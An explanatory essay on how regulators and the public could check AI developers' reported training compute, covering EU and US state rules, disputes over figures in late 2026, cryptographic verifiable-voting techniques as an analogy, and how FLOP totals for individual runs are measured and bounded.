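# Checking reported AI training compute from records of individual runs

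## What developers report about training compute and why it is hard to check

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Since 2023, governments have used it to decide which models fall under safety rules. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But developers calculate the figure themselves, and regulators who receive it or people who read it in an announcement mostly have to trust it.

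Elections have a similar problem, because a few people count the votes and everyone else has to accept the total. Cryptographers have designed voting systems in which voters can find their own ballots in a public record, and anyone can redo the sum and confirm that each ballot came from an eligible voter. Whether a similar system could work for training compute depends first on what developers count, what they must report, and how a report can be wrong.

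### Runs, operations and totals

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps for weeks or months. One continuous job of this kind is called a training run.

Most models are trained in several runs. The first is usually a long run on a broad mass of text (pretraining), which takes most of the compute. In shorter runs afterwards (post-training), the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, write code or reason at length. Post-training's share of compute is growing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). That study was prepared for the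 European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) but gives its authors' views, not the Commission's.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Totals run to 25 or 26 zeros, so people write them as powers of ten. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, but real jobs reach only part of the peak, a share called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 such chips perform about 10^19 FLOP per second, so they need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 12 days to reach 10^25. A developer that halves the stated number of chips or the stated utilisation also halves the total, and the finished model contains no record of the compute used that would expose the false figure.

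Cumulative training compute is the total compute used by every run that a rule attributes to one model. If pretraining took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later reinforcement learning (training by reward) took 3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds a legal threshold of 10^26 even though neither run does alone. The rules leave room for argument about which runs to count. For example, the recital that guides the European definition refers to activities "intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment".

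### Who has to report what

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to report training compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to show this. The provider may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

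Article 53 and Annex XI cover all general-purpose models except open-source ones below the systemic-risk threshold. Providers must keep technical documentation of the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission may fine providers who breach them. The figures go to officials, and although Article 52 provides for a public list of systemic-risk models, the list need not state how much compute any of them used.

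California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

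That report does not have to contain a compute figure. SB 53 uses training compute as a threshold for who counts as a frontier developer, and developers judge for themselves whether they have crossed it. If a company calculates that it has never trained a model with more than 9 × 10^25 operations, it does not count as a frontier developer and files nothing that anyone could dispute.

The legislature also included few ways to check what developers disclose. The bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, and lawmakers dropped an independent audit requirement before passing it. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts developers' reports to the state on critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk from public records law. The attorney general can seek civil penalties only after learning of a violation.

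*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the law is meant to work by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and having public bodies verify their claims. For training compute, this verification barely exists yet. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions with an aim toward ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In November 2026 the state government went further and recommended, but did not enact, mandatory independent testing and verification through all stages of training, including deployment, according to the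 Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with duties set to begin on 1 January 2027, also uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it puts duties only on model developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, which would have covered compute providers and auditors too. The difference matters for checking compute because companies that rent out chips have their own records of how long customers used them, and the current state laws do not require them to provide those records.

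Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to disclose the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Cloud providers were to identify foreign customers who used their hardware to train highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most serious proposals for verification also pair model reports with a list of clusters.

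### Two ways for a report to be false

Erben and colleagues worry that a provider may not comply, either by understating the compute of a run it declares or by not declaring the run at all.

Suppose a developer carries out three runs that count towards one model, using 4, 5 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The true total is 1.2 × 10^26, but the developer wants to publish 9 × 10^25. It can declare all three runs and state them as 4, 3 and 2 × 10^25, or it can declare the first two truthfully and leave out the third. To expose the understatement, someone has to show that a published record is wrong, and they can start by examining the records they have. Examining those records won't expose the omission, because they are all accurate, so someone has to show that a record is missing.

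The study's most practical suggestion for detecting understated compute is to require two estimates, one based on hardware (chips, hours, utilisation) and one based on the model (parameters and training data). A difference of more than a factor of ten would be implausible and would give the regulator evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also make its own estimate from the energy the run consumed.

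Comparing the two estimates takes little effort and helps catch sloppy reporting, but it is a weak test against a developer that lies. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so small discrepancies prove nothing. The bigger problem is that the developer supplies the inputs to both. A company that understates its chip-hours can understate its data count to match, and the two estimates will then agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

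Records from cloud companies would help check developers' reports because the developers do not produce them. They help less when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, and a determined developer can split its work across several providers. About 75% of data centres are also outside Europe, where a European regulator cannot easily reach them.

For undeclared runs, the study discusses customer identification by cloud firms, maps of large clusters, and protected channels for whistleblowers. These are meant to find out who *could* have carried out a large run, but none of them produces a list of the runs that took place. The study also discusses monitoring built into the chips, which might cover both kinds of falsehood, but reports that the technology is not available yet.

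### The figures of late 2026

The numbers were disputed very publicly in the last weeks of 2026, so all this is of more than technical interest.

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models. According to McCandlish, "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some of them took considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

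An outsider could check almost nothing here, because McCandlish named no model and gave no figure for any single one. A later clarification established that the number includes post-training, according to a forum thread that backslashN (2026) opened in *backslashN's Shortform*. In the same thread Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, observed that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have taken more. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for one family of Claude models. To fit the new statement, Nesov changed three assumptions, now supposing a different number format in training, less efficient use of chips when the model serves customers, and less training data per parameter. Other combinations would also have fitted such a vague statement, so an estimate this flexible cannot be used to detect a false report.

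Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but this test can't distinguish an efficient developer from one that understates its compute. By McCandlish's account, several Claude models would be such outliers. The explanation offered is better algorithms, which may well be right. Anthropic also argues for a lower threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect it more than most of its rivals, and this is some evidence of good faith.

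The company did publish more concrete data that day. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. OpenAI had released its own curve in November. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that labs rarely share such data. Loss is some indication of how strong a model is after pretraining, but readers cannot work out from it how much compute was used, because better methods lower the loss too. It also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

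On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden small developers with costs that rich laboratories could absorb. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later McCandlish put most of a leading developer's models for the year below 10^26. These statements can both be true if only a few very large models are near 10^27. Knowing whether the threshold is far below the frontier or fairly close to it should settle much of the dispute, but nobody outside the companies can determine this.

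The JRC study had leaned towards Sacks's position. It recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower threshold would capture too many models, including older ones unlikely to pose systemic risk. The number it would capture was very uncertain, with forecasts for three dates up to August 2026 ranging from 25 models to 2,007.

A third kind of claim is that a run did not take place. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, while smaller research continued. No record of a run can support this claim. To check it, an outsider would need to know how all of Anthropic's chips were used in those weeks and where a smaller experiment stops and the next model begins. Anthropic has said that it will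 bring in outside evaluators with access to internal data, and it now publishes measures of how it divides its compute among uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Others, including Dean and Larsen (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have proposed that companies log all their compute by workload and open the logs to audit. Either way, the public would have to trust the auditor as well as the company, which is an improvement, but not the kind that voting systems aim for.

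*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026), an article written with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and published by Our World in Data on 7 December, argues that AI companies should have to publish the training compute of their models, partly to help forecast AI progress. If progress comes mainly from more compute, the supply of chips and electricity will eventually slow it, but if it comes mainly from better methods, it could be rapid and leave governments little time to react. Researchers cannot currently separate the two effects. Most of the figures in the site's chart are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, and can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026) adds in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the models have no estimate, and that estimates are missing most often for the leading models of the past year.

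With a possible error of a factor of 30 in either direction, an outside estimate of 10^26 would be compatible with anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range that includes both the European and Californian thresholds. Publishing a figure would be better than silence, since a company takes a risk by publishing a false one. Readers would then have a more precise number, but they still could not check it.

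### Checking a figure that stays secret

Developers mostly keep their training compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure had a downside. A scheme that requires every company to disclose every run in full is therefore unlikely to succeed. With four cryptographic tools, a developer can instead commit to a figure and prove things about it without revealing it.

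A **hash function** turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. With SHA-256, a common choice, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3.

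A **commitment** uses a hash to fix a number without revealing it. Suppose a developer wants to commit to the figure 8.4 × 10^25 today and reveal it next year. If it published the hash of the figure alone, others could work out the figure, because there are only 7,200 figures with three significant digits from 10^20 up to 10^28, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second and find the match. So the developer attaches a long random number to the figure, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Next year it reveals both numbers, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the figure hasn't changed.

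A **Merkle tree** does the same for many records at once. With eight records, A to H, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then a single value called the root. The developer needs to publish only the root. To show that record C is in the tree, the developer supplies C and three other values: the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. In a tree of a million records, the proof takes only 20 such values.

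A **zero-knowledge proof**, the strangest of the four, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard illustration, Anna holds a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After enough correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. With more complex mathematics, a developer could similarly prove that a committed figure is below 10^26, or that a published total is the sum of several hidden figures.

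None of these tools can show whether the committed figure was true. If a run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer commits to 4 × 10^25, the commitment will still open correctly, the record will fit in the tree, and every proof about it will verify. The tools also cannot reveal a run that nobody recorded, because it is not in the tree. Voting systems address both problems by relying on voters, who know how they voted, and an electoral roll, which limits the number of ballots, but training runs have no equivalent of either. Could someone who does not trust the developer still check a published total from the records of individual runs?

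## How a voting tally is made checkable by anyone

In a paper election, observers can watch voters drop ballots into a locked box and watch officials count them. Nobody can watch a computer add up votes. Kremer, Ryan and Smyth warn in *Election verifiability in electronic voting protocols* (2010) that computers may alter votes without voters or observers noticing. Publishing every vote with the voter's name would expose such changes, but would end the secret ballot. Publishing only the result keeps the votes secret, but leaves nobody able to verify it, as the tutorial *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) points out. The public is in much the same position when AI developers keep the compute of each run secret.

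Cryptographers get around this by publishing the votes in encrypted form, with proofs about them. They call an election end-to-end verifiable if voters and observers can confirm the result without trusting the software, the machines or the officials. Helios, a web-based system from 2008, does this for clubs, student governments and other groups where few people would buy or coerce votes. Belenios extends Helios and had hosted more than 2,000 elections by 2023, according to Cortier, Debant and colleagues (2023). Microsoft started ElectionGuard in 2018 as a free toolkit that manufacturers can build into ordinary voting machines.

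### One ballot, from the booth to the total

Suppose Alice votes for candidate A, against candidate B, in an election that uses ElectionGuard. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. Before the election, several guardians, called trustees or tellers in other systems, together create a public key and a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a vote with the public key. Decrypting it takes the secret key, but each guardian holds only a share of that key, so a minimum number of guardians, fixed in advance, must cooperate to decrypt anything.

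When Alice has chosen, the machine encrypts a 1 for A and a 0 for B. It mixes a fresh random number into each encryption, so two votes for A look different. Otherwise anyone could encrypt a vote for A, compare it with Alice's and learn how she voted. The machine also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that each hidden number is either 0 or 1. Without this proof, a single dishonest voter could hide a large or negative number in a ballot and spoil the whole result unnoticed (Küsters and Müller, 2017, *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems*).

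The machine then hashes the encrypted ballot and prints the hash as a confirmation code, which Alice can keep. The code reveals nothing about her vote, so she can't tell from it whether the machine encrypted the right choice. A corrupt machine could display A but encrypt a vote for B.

Alice can test for this before she casts the ballot. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal the secret number it used to derive all the random ones. She can then repeat the encryption with software from a source she trusts and check whether it gives the code on her paper. Anyone can now read the opened ballot, so it doesn't count, and Alice fills in a new one and gets a new code. She can challenge that ballot too, or cast it.

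The test works because the machine commits to a code before anyone tells it whether Alice will challenge. Benaloh and colleagues report that some users of the toolkit wanted voters to announce their challenges in advance. That would ruin the test, because a corrupt machine could then encrypt the test ballots correctly and alter all the others.

The test gives more protection when more voters use it. ElectionGuard's first public election took place in Fulton, Wisconsin, in February 2020. Voters there cast 398 ballots and challenged 4, about 1% of those they prepared. If voters challenge at random at that rate, a machine that alters 20 ballots has an 82% chance of escaping detection (0.99^20), and one that alters 300 has a 5% chance. Fulton also counted its paper ballots by hand. The first hand count differed from the electronic total by one vote because someone had put a ballot in the wrong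 pile.

After the polls close, the election administrator publishes all the encrypted ballots, with the challenged ones marked. Cryptographers call this public record the bulletin board, and it is usually a web page. Alice looks for her code there. ElectionGuard can also chain the codes, so that each one depends on the previous code from the same machine. Altering one ballot then changes every later code in the chain, so any voter with a later code could notice, as could the voter whose ballot was altered.

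Multiplying the encrypted votes for A gives an encryption of their sum, so anyone can compute the encrypted total without reading any of the votes. The guardians decrypt only the totals and publish a proof that they did so correctly. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the guardians could not fake this evidence even if they all conspired with the administrator. They could, however, decrypt individual ballots, so voters depend on them for secrecy but not for a correct count.

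Splitting the key among several people can make the result impossible to decrypt if one of them loses their part. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its election on Helios with three trustees, all of whom had to take part in the decryption. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one of them lost his key and the association had to nullify the election. It started a new one immediately, according to heise online's *WTF*. ElectionGuard reduces this risk by letting the organisers require only some of the guardians for decryption, say three out of five.

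### Three kinds of verifiability

Kremer and colleagues divide the checks on an election into three, according to who can carry them out and what they need to know.

**Individual verifiability** means that a voter can check that her own ballot is on the bulletin board. Alice compares the board with her vote and the data she kept when she cast it. This check catches an official who deletes or changes her ballot. Only Alice has her data, so other people can't run the check unless she gives it to them.

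**Universal verifiability** means that anyone, using only public data, can check that the announced result matches the ballots on the board. In Helios, an observer multiplies the encrypted ballots and compares the product with the published one, checks the proof attached to each ballot and the proof of decryption, and compares the decrypted number with the announced result. These checks catch wrong addition and false decryption. Observers can write their own software for such checks, as the research organisation MITRE did for an ElectionGuard election in Preston, Idaho, in November 2022.

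**Eligibility verifiability** means that anyone can check that every counted vote came from a registered voter, and that no voter had more than one vote counted. Observers need the board and a public list of credentials, one for each person on the electoral roll. The check catches ballot stuffing, the addition of votes that no voter cast.

Earlier work had often treated eligibility as part of universal verifiability or left it out. Kremer and colleagues treated it separately and showed that Helios 2.0 had individual and universal verifiability but not eligibility verifiability, so dishonest administrators could add ballots. The Catholic University of Louvain had used this version in March 2009 to elect its president, with 25,000 eligible voters.

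A research system called Civitas has all three. Its registrars give each voter a secret credential and publish an encrypted copy of it in a list. The voter includes a separately encrypted copy in the ballot. The talliers later prove that each counted ballot matches a different credential on the list, without revealing whose it is.

The universal check is not enough, because it can pass even when the wrong candidate has won. In an election with ten people on the roll, eight vote, five for A and three for B. A corrupt server then deletes one ballot for A and adds two for B in the names of the two people who didn't vote. Anyone who adds up the nine valid ballots now on the board gets four votes for A and five for B, and the proof of decryption confirms that result.

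The sum is correct for the ballots on the board, but the board has the wrong ballots. Only the voter whose ballot was deleted can discover the deletion, and only by looking for the ballot on the board. The additions are easier to find if the names of those who voted are public, because the board has nine ballots and only eight people voted. But if the server had deleted two ballots for A and added two for B, the board would have the expected eight ballots, with three votes for A and five for B. Counting ballots would not reveal the change, so observers would have to match each ballot to a credential.

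### Clash attacks

An election result can be wrong even if every voter checks and finds a ballot. *Clash Attacks on the Verifiability of E-Voting Systems* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2012) introduced the term "clash attack" for a fraud in which corrupt machines give several voters the same receipt, so they all find the same ballot.

Suppose all ten people vote this time, six for A and four for B. The random numbers should make every encrypted ballot different, but corrupt machines can reuse them. Here the machines produce only three different ballots for the six supporters of A and give each ballot, with its code, to two people. The server posts these three ballots once each and fills the three free places with votes for B, so B wins by seven to three. All ten voters find their codes, there are ten ballots from ten voters, and the sum is correct. The six supporters of A would have to compare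 codes to notice the fraud.

The attack works on a variant of Helios that publishes ballots without names or pseudonyms. If Alice's name appeared next to her ballot, Bob could not mistake it for his own. Kremer and colleagues had excluded clashes in their formal definition, which requires that no posted ballot satisfy two voters' tests. In their analysis Helios meets this condition, but they assume that each voter has a different pseudonym and that the voting software uses fresh random numbers, and the attack succeeds when neither assumption holds.

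The same trick could work with training records. If two runs of equal size had identical records, a developer could publish one record and show it to anyone who asked about either run. Each record therefore needs something unique to its run, such as a serial number that the developer does not choose.

Küsters and Müller cite clash attacks and malformed ballots to argue that individual and universal verifiability together do not guarantee a correct result. The two properties are not strictly necessary either. In a system called sElect, the final list shows each vote beside a random number that only its voter knows, and voters look for their own pair. Outsiders cannot verify the steps between casting and the final list, but anyone who dropped even a few votes would run a high risk of being caught.

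Later definitions therefore apply to the election as a whole. Under Küsters and Müller's definition, the probability that observers accept a result that does not match the votes must stay below a stated tolerance. They allow a tolerance above zero because some voters never check.

*Election Verifiability with ProVerif* (Cheval, Cortier and Debant, 2023) uses a definition that specifies which votes an election result may contain. The result must include the votes of all honest voters who checked. It may also include any number of the votes of honest voters who did not check, and at most one extra vote for each dishonest voter.

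Suppose again that six honest people vote for A and four for B, but only four of A's supporters and two of B's check their ballots. By this definition, A must have between four and six votes and B between two and four. A corrupt server could create a tie by dropping A's two unchecked votes, but it could not make B win. In the clash attack, all ten voters checked, so the only acceptable result was six to four.

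Cheval and colleagues also proved that their definition reduces to two conditions. Each vote that a voter has checked must have its own entry in the result, and each entry must come from a legitimate voter. Their software automatically verified both conditions for versions of Helios, Belenios and two Swiss systems, mostly in about a minute or less. These results are reassuring about the protocols, but they cover only the threats and trust assumptions in the models, and some of those assumptions are hard to meet.

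### What voters and observers still have to trust

ElectionGuard verifies the number of ballots but not where they came from, so someone else has to draw up the electoral roll. In the United States the list of people who voted is public, so observers can look for invented names and compare the list with the number of ballots. Where the list is secret, observers can hardly tell whether insiders have added votes.

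Online voting makes a tally harder to check. Adida acknowledges in *Helios* (2008) that a corrupt Helios server knows every voter's password and could cast ballots in the names of people who don't vote. All the later proofs would still verify. *Machine-checked proofs for electronic voting* explains that Belenios splits this power by adding a separate registration authority. Cortier and colleagues state that the result remains verifiable as long as the voter's own device is honest and so is either the server or the registration authority.

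Enough voters also have to look for their ballots. If they don't, Adida says, Helios offers no more verification than a classic voting system. If a random 10% of voters check, someone who alters 50 ballots has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, but someone who alters only one has a 90% chance. A single ballot rarely decides an election with thousands of voters, whereas a developer may need to hide only one run out of three to get below a legal threshold. Occasional spot checks would therefore protect a compute total much less well than a vote tally.

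A voter who finds a problem must also be able to prove it. If Alice complains that her ballot is missing, the server may have deleted it, or Alice may be lying to discredit the election. Küsters and Müller argue that a system should identify who misbehaved, because no one faces consequences if the verdict is only that it was either the voters or the officials. If the server had signed a receipt when it accepted Alice's ballot, she could settle the dispute by showing the signature.

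All these checks assume that everyone sees the same bulletin board. A corrupt board could delete ten ballots from the count and show each of the ten affected voters a version that still contains their own, so all ten would believe their votes had been counted. In *Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting*, Hirschi, Schmid and Basin found attacks through the board on Helios, Belenios and Civitas. Earlier analyses had missed all of these attacks because they assumed an ideal board.

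A newer kind of bulletin board does not require any server to be honest. A server can still show people contradictory records, but the board then produces cryptographic evidence of who did it. Graf and colleagues built FabricBB, the first board with a security proof of this kind. Rausch, Huber and Küsters then designed a simple voting system that can run on any such board and proved that its results are verifiable (*Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board*, 2025). Someone still has to collect the evidence and act on it, but this is a much weaker requirement than having an honest operator.

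For training compute, making sure everyone sees the same records is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. A developer has far fewer runs than a country has voters, and one Merkle root commits to the records of every run. Regulators, newspapers and rival companies could each keep a copy of the root and compare them. If the developer signed two different roots for the same period, the two signatures would prove misconduct.

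### From ballots to training runs

A voter who opens a ballot to test it must discard it to keep the vote secret, so the ballots that count are never tested. Training records avoid this limit because a developer could show an inspector the record of a real run in confidence and still include it in the total. The inspector could also request re-execution, in which a sampled piece of the run is carried out again to see whether it gives the recorded result.

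The main disadvantage of using this method for training compute is that it relies on conflicting interests. In an election, candidate A's supporters want their votes to count, and they keep receipts that they can use against a dishonest official. A developer that wants to understate its total compute has no reason to report that one of its own runs is missing. The table compares the parts of an election with their nearest equivalents in compute reporting.

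| Part of an election | Nearest equivalent for training compute | Counterpart? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | The developer that carries out the run | Partly | Knows the true figure but may gain by lying |
| Ballot | The record of one run's compute | Yes | Also a number to be added, but not limited to 0 or 1 |
| Test ballot | Re-execution of a sampled piece of the run | Partly | Possible, but costs compute |
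| Receipt | A signed or committed record of the run | Partly | Useful only if an outsider can compare it |
| Electoral roll | A list of every run that should be reported | No | Chip registers list hardware, not runs |
| Teller | Whoever adds up the records | Partly | Usually the developer itself |
| Bulletin board | A published Merkle root of all the records | Yes | Anyone can keep and compare copies |
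| Total | The reported total | Yes | Also a sum of individual records |

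## What is counted: the unit, the run and the model

To total the compute used to train a model, someone must calculate the size of each training run, decide where it starts and stops, and decide which model it belongs to. Two honest people can therefore get different totals from the same runs. Differences in measurement usually account for less than a factor of two, but different rules about what belongs to a model can account for a factor of ten.

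### Measuring one run in two ways

The first method starts from the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds up the results, so each parameter costs about two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations each. This gives the usual formula:

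training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula fits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates compute this way. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the total would give a figure 20 times too high.

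The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, dates from 2024. Much larger models have followed it, but few developers have disclosed as much about a model of that size. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* reports that Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's stated training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

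For the second formula, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces Meta's figure of 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, equal to 78 days on 16,384 chips. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 41%, the result is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41, or about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 19% more than the first method gives.

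Two things seem to explain most of the gap. One is that the first formula omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and this computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation that includes it and gives 4.06 × 10^25. The other is that the chip-hours probably include time when the chips were not training. Meta reports more than 90% effective training time. If it lost a tenth of the chip-hours, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed figure. The match is partly luck, because Meta did not publish the exact share of time lost or how long it trained at each level of utilisation.

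The two methods are also not fully independent. In NVIDIA's instructions, the user calculates utilisation by dividing the operations the model should need for a batch of text by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the time the batch took. A mistake about the model's size therefore affects both estimates.

Llama 3.1 is a fairly good case. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The standard deviation was 0.68, so some pairs of honest estimates may differ by more than the factor of two that Erben and colleagues cite as the maximum.

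Erben and colleagues would average the two estimates to get a single figure. Their main text specifies the geometric mean and their annex specifies the harmonic mean, and the choice can matter near a threshold. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^25 and 1.44 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^25. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets developers choose either estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could then honestly report 9 × 10^25 for a model that took 1.17 × 10^26.

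### Different chips and number formats

Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 but 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100s for 25 days at 40% utilisation. The run took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer trained in BF16, or 1.7 × 10^25 if it trained in FP8. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours can't tell whether the run exceeded the European threshold.

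Erben and colleagues, the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues add that extra precision improves a model only marginally when the number of operations stays the same. Equal counting is simple, but it means that a developer who switches to FP8 can double its total without using more chips or time.

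Very short number formats are harder to account for. BitNet models store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the first formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would cut its reported compute by a factor of nearly 40. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy each operation takes, and using less energy doesn't mean performing fewer operations. In their annex, they themselves recommend counting operations equally.

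For clusters that mix several types of chip, the European Commission averages the types' peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all types reach the same utilisation. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run at 50% utilisation, and 10,000 with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 run at 30%. Together they perform 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Multiplying the average peak by the total number of chips and the average utilisation of 40% gives 1.4 × 10^19, which is 12% too high. Separate records for each type of chip avoid this error.

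Dean and Larsen would instead convert all chip-hours into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. The total measures how much capacity a job occupied, and it depends on the conversion ratio. If a new chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in one format and 5 times as fast in another, 1,000 hours on each chip add up to either 3,500 or 6,000 H100-hours. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios with each disclosure, so that readers can at least redo the conversion.

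### Where a run starts and stops

An accountant could count Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B as one run, three runs or about 700. Meta divided pretraining into three stages, with longer texts in the second and more high-quality data in the short final one. The job also stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware. At that rate, the whole job would have broken into nearly 700 pieces averaging about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

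Recording a training run as one run or as several pieces does not change the total compute, but it matters if a rule exempts small runs. If runs below 10^23 FLOP were exempt, a developer could record a larger run as separate pieces, each below that size, and report nothing. Any minimum size would therefore have to apply to the whole chain of runs that pass parameters on to one another.

Developers keep training some models after release. Suppose a developer releases a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then updates it every quarter, using another 8 × 10^24 each time. The total stays at 8 × 10^25 if the count stops at the first release, but passes 10^26 with the third update if updates count towards the same model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. The Frontier Model Forum would have developers report only the best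 variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, which saves work but leaves most variants out of the record.

A developer may also train a model on replies that an earlier version gave to paying users, so the same computation both served a customer and produced training data. Dean and Larsen list this compute as a separate category in their example disclosure, where it is 2% of the company's total.

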